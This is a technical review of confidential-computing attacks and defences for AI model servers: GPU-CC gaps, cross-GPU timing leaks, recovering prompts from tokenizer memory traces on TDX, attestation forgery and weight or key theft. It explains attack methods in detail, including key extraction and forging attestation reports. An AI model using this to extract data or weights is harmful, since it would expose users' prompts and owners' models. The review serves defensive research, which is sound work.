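The CUDA path matters most for a model server, and it's the one outsiders understand least. It carries the weights, the prompts and the programs that do the arithmetic. It also carries each program's arguments, such as input dimensions, and its launch settings, such as how much of the GPU to use.

There is good evidence that the driver encrypts the bulk data. Gu and colleagues saw the user-level driver fetch the keys for the copy engines. Asad and Grunseid counted decryption calls on a B200, and those calls account for all the data they moved. In *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Yin and Wang turned off the processor's fast encryption instructions and saw two-way transfer speed drop from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes a second, which would be hard to explain if the data crossed in plaintext.

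There is no comparable evidence for the arguments, the launch settings or the command queues. Gu and colleagues describe how NVIDIA could protect them, using the methods they saw in unified virtual memory, but call this speculation. The gap matters because an input's dimensions can reveal the length of a prompt. To settle the question, an auditor would need to read NVIDIA's source code or carefully search the staging buffers while a known model runs.

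### NVIDIA's response

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. Neither their paper nor their slides record a reply.

The Nertney and Mandakolathur white paper, which doesn't address the study, states NVIDIA's position that everything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted and that staging buffers contain only encrypted data. This appears to be true of bulk data, but it isn't true of the whole connection, because the call headers, queue pointers, SEC2 commands and some completion signals are in plaintext.

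### What Blackwell GPUs change

The H100 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation. The next generation, Blackwell, can also encrypt traffic over NVLink. On Hopper, a guest with several GPUs has to take all eight in the machine. On the Blackwell B300, the host can divide the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight and give each group to a different guest.

This flexibility gives the host the new role of setting up the switches that connect the GPUs, which it does with a program called Fabric Manager. Yin and Wang, who work for the confidential-computing company Phala, found that a guest can check its GPUs but can't use attestation to check Fabric Manager, its configuration or the routes it has programmed. If the host misroutes data, NVLink encryption should still keep it unreadable.

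Yin and Wang also question Asad and Grunseid's description of Blackwell's GPU memory as encrypted. They say the data is unencrypted and protected by access rules, as on Hopper. On a B300 with GPU-CC on, matrix multiplication ran at 99.8 percent of its normal speed and a memory test at 91 percent. Those speeds fit their explanation but don't prove it, since hardware memory encryption can be fast too. An owner worried about physical attacks should get a clear answer from NVIDIA on whether the memory is encrypted.

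### Trusted I/O

Blackwell's other planned change, trusted I/O, would remove the staging buffers for GPU traffic. A guest would accept the GPU into its protected environment and let it read private memory directly. Intel's processor support for this is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO. The TDISP standard sets the rules for adding a device to a guest and removing it.

First, a trusted component on the processor, such as Intel's TDX module, checks the GPU's identity and firmware. It passes the evidence to the guest, which decides whether to accept the GPU. The processor then allows the GPU to reach that guest's private memory. The IOMMU, which translates the addresses devices use, enforces the limits on this access. The hardware at each end of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic and marks each packet that belongs to the trusted connection.

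The driver could then keep its queues, headers and semaphores in private memory, which would close most of the leaks in the table of data paths. NVIDIA would have to redesign the driver to do this. Link encryption alone doesn't hide when the GPU is busy or how much data it moves.

Trusted I/O would also add more settings that have to be correct, like the routing rules exploited in the Fabricked attack on AMD processors. That attack worked because the security processor relied on those rules and the host could change them. Intel has already had to issue a security advisory about the encrypted PCIe link.

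NVIDIA has a commercial reason to finish the work, because the staging buffers are slow. Yin and Wang measured transfers from the guest to a B300 through one connection at 11.3 gigabytes a second with GPU-CC on and 55.5 with it off.

But the evidence up to June 2026 shows no deployment of trusted I/O with NVIDIA's GPUs:

- Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) list the single-GPU modes for two Blackwell products, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000, as using staging buffers.
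- Gu and colleagues cite the notes for a later driver, version 590, in which both Hopper and Blackwell still depend on staging buffers. They add that Linux gained initial support for link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more to follow.
- Yin and Wang found staging buffers in use on a B300 in May 2026, and left trusted I/O for future work.
- Asad and Grunseid found the same on a B200 in June 2026, with driver version 595.

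An owner with a Blackwell GPU therefore gets trusted I/O only if the processor, firmware, driver and any PCIe switch in between also support it. Until the owner can confirm that they do, it's safer to assume that the host can see what Gu and colleagues found it could see on the H100.

### A timing channel between separate GPUs

Another customer on the same machine may be able to learn something about a model server without controlling the host. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed this for two customers with a GPU each. The GPUs shared no NVLink connection, but both reached the machine's main memory through the same controller.

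The attacker's program repeatedly reads its own buffer in main memory and times each read. When the victim's GPU moves data to main memory, the attacker's reads slow down. The attacker never accesses the victim's data and needs no administrator rights.

The delay depends mainly on how many different memory pages the victim uses. In one test, the victim moved data at a constant 4 gigabytes a second. The attacker's reads stayed close to their normal speed when the victim kept reusing a small area of memory, but took about 80 nanoseconds longer when it spread the traffic over a large area. The attacker could tell the two cases apart every time. The delay grew with the size of the area and levelled off at around 24 MiB.

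Song and colleagues trace the delay to the IOMMU, which caches a few recent address translations. When a device uses too many pages, the IOMMU has to look up the rest in main memory, and those lookups compete with the attacker's reads. The signal disappeared when the researchers turned address translation off and returned when they turned it back on. When the victim used a different memory controller, the delay fell from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one. The researchers didn't observe the lookups directly, but these controls make their explanation convincing.

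They used the channel in three ways:

| Use | Result | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Secret communication between two cooperating customers | 20 bits a second, with almost no errors | A program on each GPU |
| Estimating the length of a model's reply | A rank correlation of 0.99 with the true length | The model keeps sending data to main memory while it writes |
| Detecting that a model refused a request | Balanced accuracy of up to 95.5 percent | Refusals are shorter than other replies |

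The attacks on language models covered five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. These attacks work on models that keep part of their data in main memory because it doesn't fit on the GPU. A production setup that sent data in short bursts didn't leak enough to exploit. Even under good conditions, the full attack failed on about a third of new victim processes, usually because the attacker couldn't separate one reply from the next.

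Song and colleagues demonstrated the channel between processes, containers and user accounts, but not with confidential VMs or GPU-CC, so their results don't show whether GPU-CC would stop the attack. Encryption alone wouldn't stop it, because the attacker measures delays and never reads the data. GPU-CC's limits on precise timers may not help either, because the attacker uses the GPU's global timer, which Asad and Grunseid could still read with GPU-CC on.

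The staging buffers might weaken the signal by accident. They are small, and if the driver keeps reusing a few of them, the GPU touches far fewer pages than a strong signal requires. Trusted I/O could reverse this by letting the GPU use large areas of private memory directly. Nobody appears to have tested either case, and someone should before cloud providers adopt trusted I/O on machines shared by several customers.

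The paper proposes two defences. The provider can place customers on separate memory controllers, which almost removed the signal. Alternatively, the victim can make its memory use look the same whatever it is doing, which left the attacker only able to guess. A model owner who rents the whole machine doesn't share it with other customers who could use this channel. The host doesn't need the channel, because it can watch the staging buffers directly.

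## What can the host learn about prompts and replies?

The host can recover most of a prompt's text from an Intel TDX guest without decrypting the guest's memory. In *TDXRay* (2026), Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues did this by watching which parts of memory the guest used while preparing prompts for a language model. That preparation runs on the CPU, so a confidential GPU doesn't protect it.

A language model works on numbers, so the server first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each token's number in a table of a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own place in the table. Memory encryption hides the table's contents, but the vocabulary is usually public, so an attacker who sees which places the server reads can work out the text.

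### Seeing which page the guest touches

A guest's own tables turn a program's address into a "guest-physical" address, and a second set of tables turns that into a location in the machine's memory. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the host controls the second set and can mark a page as missing. When the guest next tries to use that page, it stops with a page fault, and the host learns which page it tried to use. Researchers described this technique, the controlled-channel attack, for SGX in 2015.

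On TDX, only the trusted TDX module can edit the second set of tables. The host still has to reorganise memory and move guests between machines, so the module gives it calls to block and unblock parts of a guest's memory. When a guest accesses a blocked page, the guest stops and the host receives the page's address.

To trace a program, the host blocks the pages it wants to watch. When the guest touches one, the host records the page, unblocks it and lets the guest continue. When the guest touches another blocked page, the host blocks the first one again. This gives an ordered list of page visits with almost no noise, and it is much faster than single-stepping. Pages are normally 4 kilobytes, but the host can merge them into 2-megabyte pages to search a large area quickly, then split the interesting ones again.

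Google's security reviewers had warned in 2023 that a host might misuse these calls, but they had no TDX hardware to test it on.

### Narrowing a page to 64 bytes

One page holds about 59 tokens of the vocabulary that the researchers attacked, so knowing the page isn't enough to identify the token. The researchers used the processor's caches to narrow the location to a single 64-byte cache line.

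The host can try to read a line of the guest's memory using the wrong encryption key. The read returns only zeros, but its timing depends on whether the guest has recently used that line. The processor doesn't cache a line under two keys at once, so it has to remove the guest's copy first, which delays the read. A read took about 350 clock ticks if the guest hadn't used the line. On one processor, it took over 150 ticks more if the guest had read the line, and longer still if the guest had written to it. This method tests one exact line, whereas in Prime and Probe, unrelated data that shares a cache slot can confuse the attacker.

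Three variants avoid measuring time. The first reads a counter of internal processor events. The second puts the read in a hardware transaction, a group of memory accesses that the processor either completes together or cancels. The processor cancels the transaction if the guest's line is in the core's L1 cache. The third uses an instruction that puts a core to sleep until something accesses a chosen address.

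Hornetz and colleagues compared the methods on an old AES implementation that uses lookup tables, with 1,000 runs each:

| Method | Encryptions per tested value | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing the read | 2,000 | 99.4% | 1.84 seconds |
| Event counter | 100 | 100% | 0.17 seconds |
| Failed transaction | 100 | 100% | 0.09 seconds |
| Sleep instruction | 5,000 | 97.7% | 0.24 seconds |

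Hornetz and colleagues say on their project page that all four methods recover the secret key. The experiment in the paper shows that the probes are accurate, but it recovered only part of the key's first byte.

The researchers' tracing tool combines page faults with the first three methods. Cached lines can disappear before the host checks them, so the host also blocks a page that the guest uses just after each lookup. When the guest reaches that page, the host probes the cache immediately.

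### From memory accesses to words

The researchers attacked llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. llama.cpp keeps its vocabulary in a hash map. A hash function turns a piece of text into a bucket number, and each bucket has a list of entries stored in different parts of memory. The program searches that bucket's list until it finds the entry that matches the text.

In one of the paper's examples, the program looks up "Hello" in bucket 2,813, whose list starts with "PAINT", followed by "Hello". The host sees the guest visit the page that holds "PAINT", the page that holds "Hello", and then the page that marks the end of the lookup. The program stops when it finds a match, so the last entry it visited must be the token.

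The cache lines touched on the second page also hold part of the entry for "fection". But the hash function is public, so the host knows that "fection" is in bucket 1,712 and can rule it out. In the same way, a lookup that passes "Gener" and "thereum" and stops at a third entry in bucket 3,642 must be for "World".

If the first entry in a bucket matches, the host sees only one page and has less information to tell neighbouring entries apart. The researchers then chose the candidate closest to the start of the page, which was usually right. The tokenizer also looks up many pieces of text that aren't in the vocabulary. These lookups fail after reaching the end of the list, and the host records the last entry by mistake.

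These false entries do little to hide the prompt, because llama.cpp divides a long stretch of text into valid tokens and looks them up in order before it assigns the final numbers. The trace therefore contains the prompt in readable sections, surrounded by fragments from earlier lookups. The researchers used another language model, GPT5-nano, to pick out the prompt.

### Preparing the attack

The host first has to find the vocabulary in the guest's memory. Llama 3.2 has 128,256 tokens, which take up 2,175 pages. Each token is always at the same position within its page, but the pages are scattered unpredictably. The host only needs to identify one token on each page to locate the rest.

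To do this, the researchers sent the server prompts that repeated a chosen token and looked for pages whose visit counts rose with the number of repetitions. The search took about ten seconds per page, or roughly six hours and 4,000 prompts in total. They calculate that testing 50 tokens at once would reduce the number of prompts to about 120.

The map remains valid until the server program restarts, so an attacker can prepare once and then attack every later user until that restart. The attacker must be able to submit prompts, which a host could do by signing up as an ordinary customer.

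### What the attack recovered

The test guest had a single virtual core and 8 GB of memory, and ran the model on the CPU. The researchers used the one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They sent 500 questions from a public dataset, one at a time, and traced each only once. In these tests they assumed the preparation had already succeeded.

They scored each result by comparing the recovered text P′ with the original P:

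similarity = 1 − d(P, P′) / max(|P|, |P′|)

Here d is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, and |P| is the length of P. A second experiment used 500 invented customer profiles containing names, addresses and card details.

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of the questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered exactly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
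| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 | 14 |
| Average time to tokenize a question during the attack | 62 milliseconds | 346 milliseconds |
| Profiles that revealed complete card details | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles that revealed the social security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The profiles are stronger evidence than the questions. GPT5-nano might have repaired some questions by guessing likely words, so the question scores could partly reflect the model's knowledge of English. In the profile test, the researchers used no language model and counted a detail only if it appeared exactly in the raw output, so guessing can't explain a match on a random card number. Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *SNPeek*, argue for this kind of standard, which measures an attack's success by how much it improves on what the attacker could have guessed without it.

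The delays are too short for most users to notice.

### Would it work on a production server?

The attack recovers prompts, not weights, and the attacker needs only the model's vocabulary, not its weights. Companies that adapt a public model usually keep its vocabulary, so encrypting their modified weights doesn't protect prompts from this attack. An attacker would need a different method for a model with a secret vocabulary, though Hornetz and colleagues consider such models rare.

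A busy server tokenizes many prompts at once on several cores, which would mix their traces. The researchers tested one core and one prompt at a time, so they didn't show that an attacker could separate mixed traces.

Some tokenizers also use a random hash function. Hugging Face's widely used library picks a new one whenever the server starts. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *OTRO* that TDXRay's preparation stage overcomes this randomness. They are probably right, because the random layout stays fixed after the server starts and the attacker can study it by sending known prompts. However, that stage was tested only on llama.cpp, which always uses the same layout. Hornetz and colleagues say only that a secret hash would make their TDXRay attack harder but wouldn't be a complete defence.

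A confidential GPU would hide the tokenizer's memory accesses from the host only if the tokenizer ran on it too. When Lee and colleagues tried this, tokenization became 632 times slower. GPUs are fast when they apply the same steps to a lot of data at once, but each step of tokenization depends on the previous one.

### Recovering replies

Detokenization, which turns the model's output from token numbers back into text, also normally runs on the CPU. In llama.cpp, each token number points directly to an entry in an array. Each entry is 40 bytes, so a 64-byte cache line can hold parts of several. Hornetz and colleagues didn't test whether a host could still identify the exact entry, but they expect it could under ideal conditions, by noticing which boundary between cache lines the access crosses.

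*Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) shows that this step leaks information about the reply, though the model was not running in a TEE. The attacker is a program on the same computer as the model, without administrator rights. It detects when the server runs the detokenizer's code, then uses Prime and Probe to see which parts of the cache the server used. Many tokens produce similar patterns, so the researchers group them and train a language model to turn the sequence of groups into likely text. The reconstructed text captures the meaning of the reply but not always its exact words.

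The attacker in that study relies on sharing the detokenizer's code with the victim and running on the same physical core. A confidential VM wouldn't share its code with the host. But the host can time its measurements with page faults and probe the cache more precisely, so an operator should assume that the host can recover replies too.

### Models that skip part of their weights

Most of a language model's arithmetic reveals little through memory accesses, because a conventional model uses all of its weights for every token. Some software saves time by skipping weights that won't affect the result, and which weights it skips depends on the text.

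In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) exploited this on a TDX guest running PowerInfer, a program that skips inactive neurons. Neurons are the small units whose outputs a layer combines. In the models they studied, each neuron was active for 1.5 to 25.7 percent of tokens on average.

The host first learns where each neuron's weights are in memory by watching the guest read the model from disk and noting which new memory pages it uses. While the model runs, the host blocks the pages for a chosen set of neurons and records which of those pages the guest tries to access. The attacker also runs a separate copy of the model to rank the words most likely to come next, and picks the first word whose pattern of active neurons matches the recorded accesses.

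Watching 100 neurons in the first layer was enough to recover both prompts and replies. The recovered text scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, where 1 means a perfect match. The attack slowed the model by 3.7 to 7.2 percent.

Unlike the tokenizer attack, this one requires the attacker to have the base model's weights. It still worked when a small set of fine-tuning changes was kept secret, but the attacker then had to watch 400 neurons. This version of the attack doesn't work if all the model's weights are secret. It also doesn't work if the whole model runs on a confidential GPU, because the host can't block individual pages of the GPU's protected memory.

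### The evidence on AMD processors

TDXRay's cache probes depend on Intel hardware, but hosts can also trace memory accesses on AMD. Zhang and colleagues built a toolkit for SEV-SNP that records page faults, cache activity, performance counters and changes in encrypted memory. The host reduces noise in the cache measurements by using processor settings that restrict the shared cache.

The tests covered three kinds of private data service, including database lookups and counts of common entries across many users' devices, but no language models. In one test, a program inside the guest deliberately leaked data to the host at 497 kilobits a second. That rate measures how much the channel can carry when the sender cooperates, so it doesn't show how fast a host could take data from an honest guest.

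*Lost in the Pages* (2025) reports that tracing page faults alone on SEV-SNP was enough to recover much of a confidential program in WebAssembly, a portable code format. Recovering a prompt from an AMD guest's tokenizer therefore looks feasible, but these studies don't demonstrate it.

### Reading zeros through AMD's encryption

Another weakness of AMD guests is that on many machines the host can read the ciphertext of their memory. The cipher depends on the physical address, so the same 16 bytes always produce the same ciphertext at a given address. They produce different ciphertext at other addresses, which makes it hard to compare pages.

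In *Relocate-Vote*, Yan, Huang and colleagues got around this with a command that hosts normally use to reorganise memory. They moved many of a guest's pages, one after another, to the same physical location. At each position in the page, the most common ciphertext almost certainly represented zeros, since zero is the most common value in memory. Sampling 4,096 pages took about eight seconds. They could then move any page to that location and, in about two milliseconds, see which of its 16-byte blocks contained only zeros.

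They used this to attack a 13-billion-parameter language model whose activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The pattern of zeros depends on the text. For each token, a layer of the model produces 13,824 numbers. Each encrypted block holds four of these, so the host gets 3,456 yes-or-no answers, one per block.

Every test prompt asked for the latitude and longitude of a named place, and the attacker tried to work out its location. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on 31,668 places and tested it on another 7,917. It explained about 80 percent of the variation in the coordinates, compared with about 90 percent in earlier work that used the AI model's complete internal values. Its predictions are accurate enough to identify the continent in most cases.

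This is much weaker than recovering a prompt, because the attacker already knew everything except the place name. The researchers also simulated what the host would see instead of reading it from a running guest. They did run the underlying technique against real guests on an EPYC 7543. In those tests, they recovered the rough shape of a head scan and narrowed the location of a program's main library from 8.4 million possibilities to around 100 or fewer.

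AMD's remedy is ciphertext hiding, which stops the host from reading a guest's encrypted memory. It requires a fifth-generation EPYC processor or newer and a particular memory mode, and the guest has to request it in its launch policy. When Yan and colleagues checked Amazon, Microsoft and Google in 2025, none offered it. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues wrote that KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, didn't support it yet. TDX always blocks the host from reading a guest's encrypted memory.

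### Hiding the lookups

Software can prevent the tokenizer attack by making its lookups data-oblivious, so the host sees the same kind of access pattern whatever the prompt contains. The simplest method reads the entire table for every lookup, but this is slow. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) requires less work. It stores the data in a shuffled order and changes that order over time, so the memory locations the host sees are unrelated to the entries the program looks up.

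Hornetz and colleagues stored Llama 3.2's vocabulary in an oblivious map built this way. Lookups were 52 to 369 times slower than with an ordinary map, but still took microseconds per token. They consider this acceptable for short prompts, since running the model takes much longer, but think long prompts need a more efficient design.

The map gives every entry the same amount of space, so its designer has to set a maximum token length. With a 16-byte limit, the map was missing 0.045 percent of the tokens in a large collection of Wikipedia text, compared with about 10 percent with an 8-byte limit.

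These measurements cover only lookups, on a desktop processor without TDX. Lee and colleagues tested a similar design in a complete server with a TDX guest and an H100 GPU. Tokenization took 19 times as long, and users waited about three times as long for the first word of a reply, or five times in the worst case. The two studies are compatible because a fast GPU leaves less time to hide a slow tokenizer. But Lee and colleagues are wrong to say that TDXRay found the defence impractical.

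They propose a faster design based on square-root ORAM. The program reads one place in the shuffled table for each lookup and keeps the result in a small private store. If it needs the same entry again, it uses the stored copy and reads an unused dummy entry from the table, so the host never sees a repeat. In the standard design, a table with a million entries has about a thousand dummies, and the program has to reshuffle everything after a thousand lookups.

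The lookups alone made tokenization 3.6 times slower, and with the shuffling it was 114 times slower. Lee and colleagues avoid most of that delay by keeping several shuffled copies of the table. One copy answers lookups while the program shuffles the others in the background, which is easy because the vocabulary never changes. They also tokenize long prompts in sections, so the GPU can start on the first section while the CPU prepares the next.

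For long, realistic prompts, three of the four models tested reportedly had no extra wait for the first word. The exception was the smallest, Gemma-3-4B, probably because it gives the GPU less work to do while the CPU shuffles.

The design also covers replies, but some information still leaks. The host can see the prompt's total length and roughly how many lookups it needed, though dummy lookups make that count less precise. Another part of the tokenizer can reveal the length of each word and its number of tokens. Lee and colleagues say the attacker already knows both from the prompt's length, but the total doesn't give the length of each word. A sequence of word lengths could help someone recognise a familiar text.

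On AMD hardware, an operator should use an oblivious tokenizer together with ciphertext hiding. Zhang and colleagues found that even a carefully written ORAM could leak on SEV-SNP when the host could read the encrypted memory, because changes in the ciphertext showed which data had changed.

### Changes to the processor

Protecting the tokenizer doesn't protect other programs in the guest. Hornetz and colleagues suggest several changes to TDX itself, none of which they could test:

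- Intel could let a guest turn off the block and unblock calls, or fix the state of chosen pages. This would stop the page tracing, but the host would lose some ability to move the guest or reclaim its memory.
- The caches could treat lines with different encryption keys as separate, so that the host's read no longer disturbs the guest's line.
- The processor could make every attempt by the host to read private memory fail, or take the same time.

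The last two target the probes in which the host reads the guest's memory. They wouldn't necessarily stop the sleep-instruction method, which waits for the guest's own accesses, and they wouldn't stop Prime and Probe, in which the attacker reads only its own memory. The researchers also suggest that a guest could count its own page faults and cache misses and raise an alarm when they increase. That might catch the current attack, but a cautious attacker could watch fewer pages. Restarting the server often would make the attacker's map useless, though the attacker could rebuild it faster with the shorter preparation method.

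The researchers found that all three generations of TDX processor they tested were vulnerable. They reported their findings to Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025.

### The size and timing of replies on the network

Even if the server is perfectly oblivious, encrypted replies reveal some information as they travel to the user, because anyone on the network path, including the host, can measure them.

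The leak occurs because many services stream replies, sending each token as soon as the model generates it so that the user can start reading. Encryption hides the text but adds only a fixed amount to its length. *NetEcho* (2025) describes how an attacker subtracts that amount to get the number of characters in each token. If a packet contains several tokens, the attacker learns only their combined length.

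If a medical assistant ends a sentence with either "benign" or "malignant" and sends the word as a single token, the packet would be three bytes longer for "malignant". The host learns little from one packet, since many words have nine letters, but a reply of several hundred tokens gives a long sequence of lengths, and far fewer replies fit the whole sequence.

Timing also reveals information. *Whisper Leak* (2025) points to methods that speed up a model by different amounts depending on the text. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them, so predictable text arrives in larger bursts. Carlini and Nasr, as cited by Hornetz and colleagues, concluded that someone who only observes network traffic can learn limited information from timing, such as a conversation's topic.

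One of a server's two main defenses is to pad each packet to a fixed size, which hides the length of individual tokens but not how many there are. The longest token in Llama 3.1's vocabulary has 256 characters, so padding every token to that length would turn a 500-token reply into about 128 kilobytes. That is far more than the text needs but small for a modern web page.

The server can also batch tokens and send them at regular intervals. An observer then sees only the total length of each batch, not the timing of tokens within it, but the user waits longer for each piece of text. If the server combines the two methods, every batch looks the same and only the number of batches varies with the reply. To hide that number as well, the server would have to send empty batches at the end to bring the reply up to one of a few standard lengths.

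The guest has to do all of this before it encrypts the reply, because the host handles everything afterwards. Padding is also less effective against the host than against other observers. The host can watch the staging buffers between the CPU and the GPU, and may be able to tell from their activity when the model stops generating, even if the guest keeps sending empty packets.

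## Could the weights themselves be taken this way?

Most of the leaks researchers have demonstrated are far too slow to copy a large model's weights, but several are fast enough to steal a key that unlocks them. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte. ÆPIC Leak, in which the host reads stale data from an Intel processor's interrupt registers, yielded 334.8 bytes a second at its more accurate setting. Copying the model at that speed would take about 95 years, but a 32-byte key would take about a tenth of a second.

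| Channel | Speed | 32-byte key | 1 terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeSee, which reads a guest's memory through false exceptions | About 74 bytes a second | Under half a second | About 430 years |
| ÆPIC Leak, accurate setting | 334.8 bytes a second | 0.1 seconds | About 95 years |
| ÆPIC Leak, fast setting | 1.76 kilobytes a second | 0.02 seconds | About 18 years |
| A network connection from inside the guest | 10 gigabits a second | Almost no time | About 13 minutes |

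These figures only illustrate the difference in scale. ÆPIC Leak missed most of each memory page and sometimes picked up another program's data, so real thefts took longer than the table suggests. Intel has released fixes for ÆPIC Leak, and Linux has a fix that prevents WeSee's memory reads.

### Stealing the key to the stored weights

With the data key and a copy of the encrypted weight file, an attacker can decrypt the whole model on another computer.

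A partial key can still be useful to an attacker. ÆPIC Leak could read only 12 of every 16 bytes, so Borrello and colleagues got 96 bits of a 128-bit AES key from one processor register. They found the other 32 bits in a register while a different function was running, but they could also have guessed them, because a desktop processor can try all 4.3 billion possibilities in 10.7 seconds. If a quarter of a 256-bit key were missing, trying every possibility at the same speed would take about 1,450 years, so the attacker would have to find the missing bits elsewhere.

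Weights would have to be recovered more accurately. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that one to five wrong values among about ten million can stop a model from working. That figure is from attacks that deliberately change the most damaging values, so random errors would probably do less harm. But an attacker who recovered only 37.5 percent of the weights would have little chance of running the model.

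Changing the key after a theft doesn't protect copies the attacker already has, because the old key still opens them. Giving each server its own key doesn't help much either if each server holds the whole model, since the attacker needs only one copy. If the model is split across several machines, encrypting each machine's part under a separate key would help more, because the theft of one key would expose only one part.

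### Forging the attestation report

An attacker who steals an attestation key can obtain the data key without breaking into a genuine guest. They can run their own software on an unprotected machine and use the stolen key to sign a report containing the launch digest that the key server expects and their own public key. The key server then encrypts the data key to that public key.

One compromised processor can be enough to take the weights, even if the owner's servers are secure. Borrello and colleagues warned that keys from a single up-to-date machine would let an attacker imitate SGX enclaves anywhere. Intel's fixes stopped attackers from using ÆPIC Leak to get the keys, but in 2025 researchers found another way to get them by attaching hardware to the memory.

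In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe an interposer, a device that records the traffic between a processor and one of its memory modules. They built it from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The traffic is encrypted, but on the server processors they tested, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

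The researchers used this to attack the code that signs attestation data. The code builds a table of values, then uses a few bits of a secret number at a time to pick entries from it. The researchers matched the ciphertexts of the table's entries with those that appeared later to learn which entries the code had picked, and therefore the bits. They could recover the key from a single signing operation.

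The stolen key was Intel's provisioning certification key, which certifies a machine's attestation keys. It came from a machine with Intel's best security status, "UpToDate". With the stolen key, Chuang and colleagues could create their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report they liked. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes and reports that one forged TDX quote passed verification at the highest level despite containing nonsensical measurements.

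Checking the GPU as well didn't prevent the deception. The researchers presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran programs without TEE protection, including a front end for a language model. The guest normally checks the GPU, but here the attacker had replaced the guest, so no trustworthy software was left to do the check.

Chuang and colleagues didn't steal a model's weights this way, but a key server that relied on the same checks would have sent them the data key.

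An attacker can also use the interposer to extract keys directly from an application. Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private programs in SGX enclaves, gives all its validating machines the same master key. The researchers extracted one machine's private key and used it to obtain the master key, without forging a report. Model servers that share one data key have the same weakness.

The TEE.fail researchers had already published a similar physical attack, WireTap, and an independent group had published another, Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a response to the attack of the same name, describes the two earlier attacks as specific to third-generation Xeon platforms with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5 memory, which Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 use.

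Intel said the new research didn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position about SEV-SNP and says AMD plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that microcode can't change how current processors encrypt memory. On AMD's Zen 5, the researchers also extracted signing keys from a guest protected by ciphertext hiding, which restricts the hypervisor but not a device on the memory bus.

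The model owner can still limit the damage by checking which machine is requesting the key. Some blockchain projects now verify that a processor is in a secure data centre, and some accept only processors on a list. A list should suit a model owner, who usually knows which servers it rents. The key server would then refuse a report from any other processor, even if its signature is valid. This stops a stranger who buys a Xeon and extracts its key at home, but the owner still depends on the data centre's physical security, because a technician who can open a listed server could still extract that server's key.

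### Taking over the guest

An attacker who gains control of the guest can take the weights as fast as the machine can transfer them. The host can try to gain control by injecting false interrupts, as in Heckler and WeSee, or by supplying malicious firmware tables. An outsider might instead exploit an ordinary bug in the serving software.

A confidential GPU offers little protection at this point, since the guest handles the weights before the GPU does. Gu and colleagues point out that the guest also has full power to configure the GPU. They add that many known attacks on GPU hardware assume direct access to the GPU, so breaking into the guest makes those attacks possible too. But the attacker may not need them, because anyone with administrator access to the guest can fetch the encrypted file, decrypt it with the data key as the guest normally would, and save the weights.

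The attacker then has to get a terabyte out of the data centre, which gives the owner another chance to stop the theft. A server that generates 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs to send only 40 kilobytes of text a second. If the owner caps its outgoing traffic at 100 kilobytes a second, copying 1 terabyte takes about 116 days instead of 13 minutes. The owner then has much longer to notice the intrusion, and may have replaced the model before the attacker finishes.

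A cap on each server becomes less useful as the service grows. An attacker who controls 1,000 such servers could take a different part of the model from each and finish in under three hours. The owner would also need to look for unusual patterns across all the servers.

Padding replies to hide their length also makes a cap weaker. For example, padding every token to 256 bytes makes a reply about 64 times as large. The cap has to allow for the padding, and a compromised guest could fill that space with pieces of the weights. Encryption would make these replies look the same as normal ones. An owner therefore has to weigh the privacy of users' replies against a tighter cap on the server's traffic.

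The cap also has to be enforced where the attacker can't change it. A firewall inside the guest is useless once the attacker controls the guest. A hostile host can bypass the guest's network connection, because the guest can write plaintext weights to shared memory and the host can read them there. Equipment at the edge of the data centre can still slow down an intruder who controls only the servers. It offers little protection if the cloud provider is the thief, since the provider runs that equipment and could carry a disk out of the building.

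A 32-byte key fits in a single network packet, so no practical cap on traffic would stop its theft. A cap helps against key theft only if it keeps the encrypted weight file from leaving. Owners therefore have a good reason to restrict copies of that file, even though it's unreadable without the key.

### Reconstructing a model from bus traffic

An attacker may also learn part of a model by watching it run. Gu and colleagues cite studies by Hu and colleagues (2020) and Zhu and colleagues (2021) showing that an attacker could reconstruct deep learning models from traffic on the memory and PCIe buses. On a server without confidential computing, the weights cross PCIe in plaintext when the server loads the model, so a device on the link could record them.

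CPU TEEs now encrypt the traffic to main memory, and GPU-CC encrypts bulk data on its way to the GPU. Gu and colleagues say this makes the earlier kind of analysis "more challenging". Someone recording the link can no longer see the values of the weights, but can still see the size, direction and timing of the transfers.

The host can roughly estimate the number of parameters from the total size, but it can already do that from the size of the encrypted file. If the software loads one layer at a time and pauses in between, the host might also be able to count the layers and estimate their sizes. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, the host can still time the prompts, commands and replies, and that timing may depend on the model's structure.

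None of this should reveal the weights' values, as long as a block of weights takes up the same space and time whatever numbers it contains. Software that compresses the weights, or skips those that are zero, could make the space or time depend on their values.

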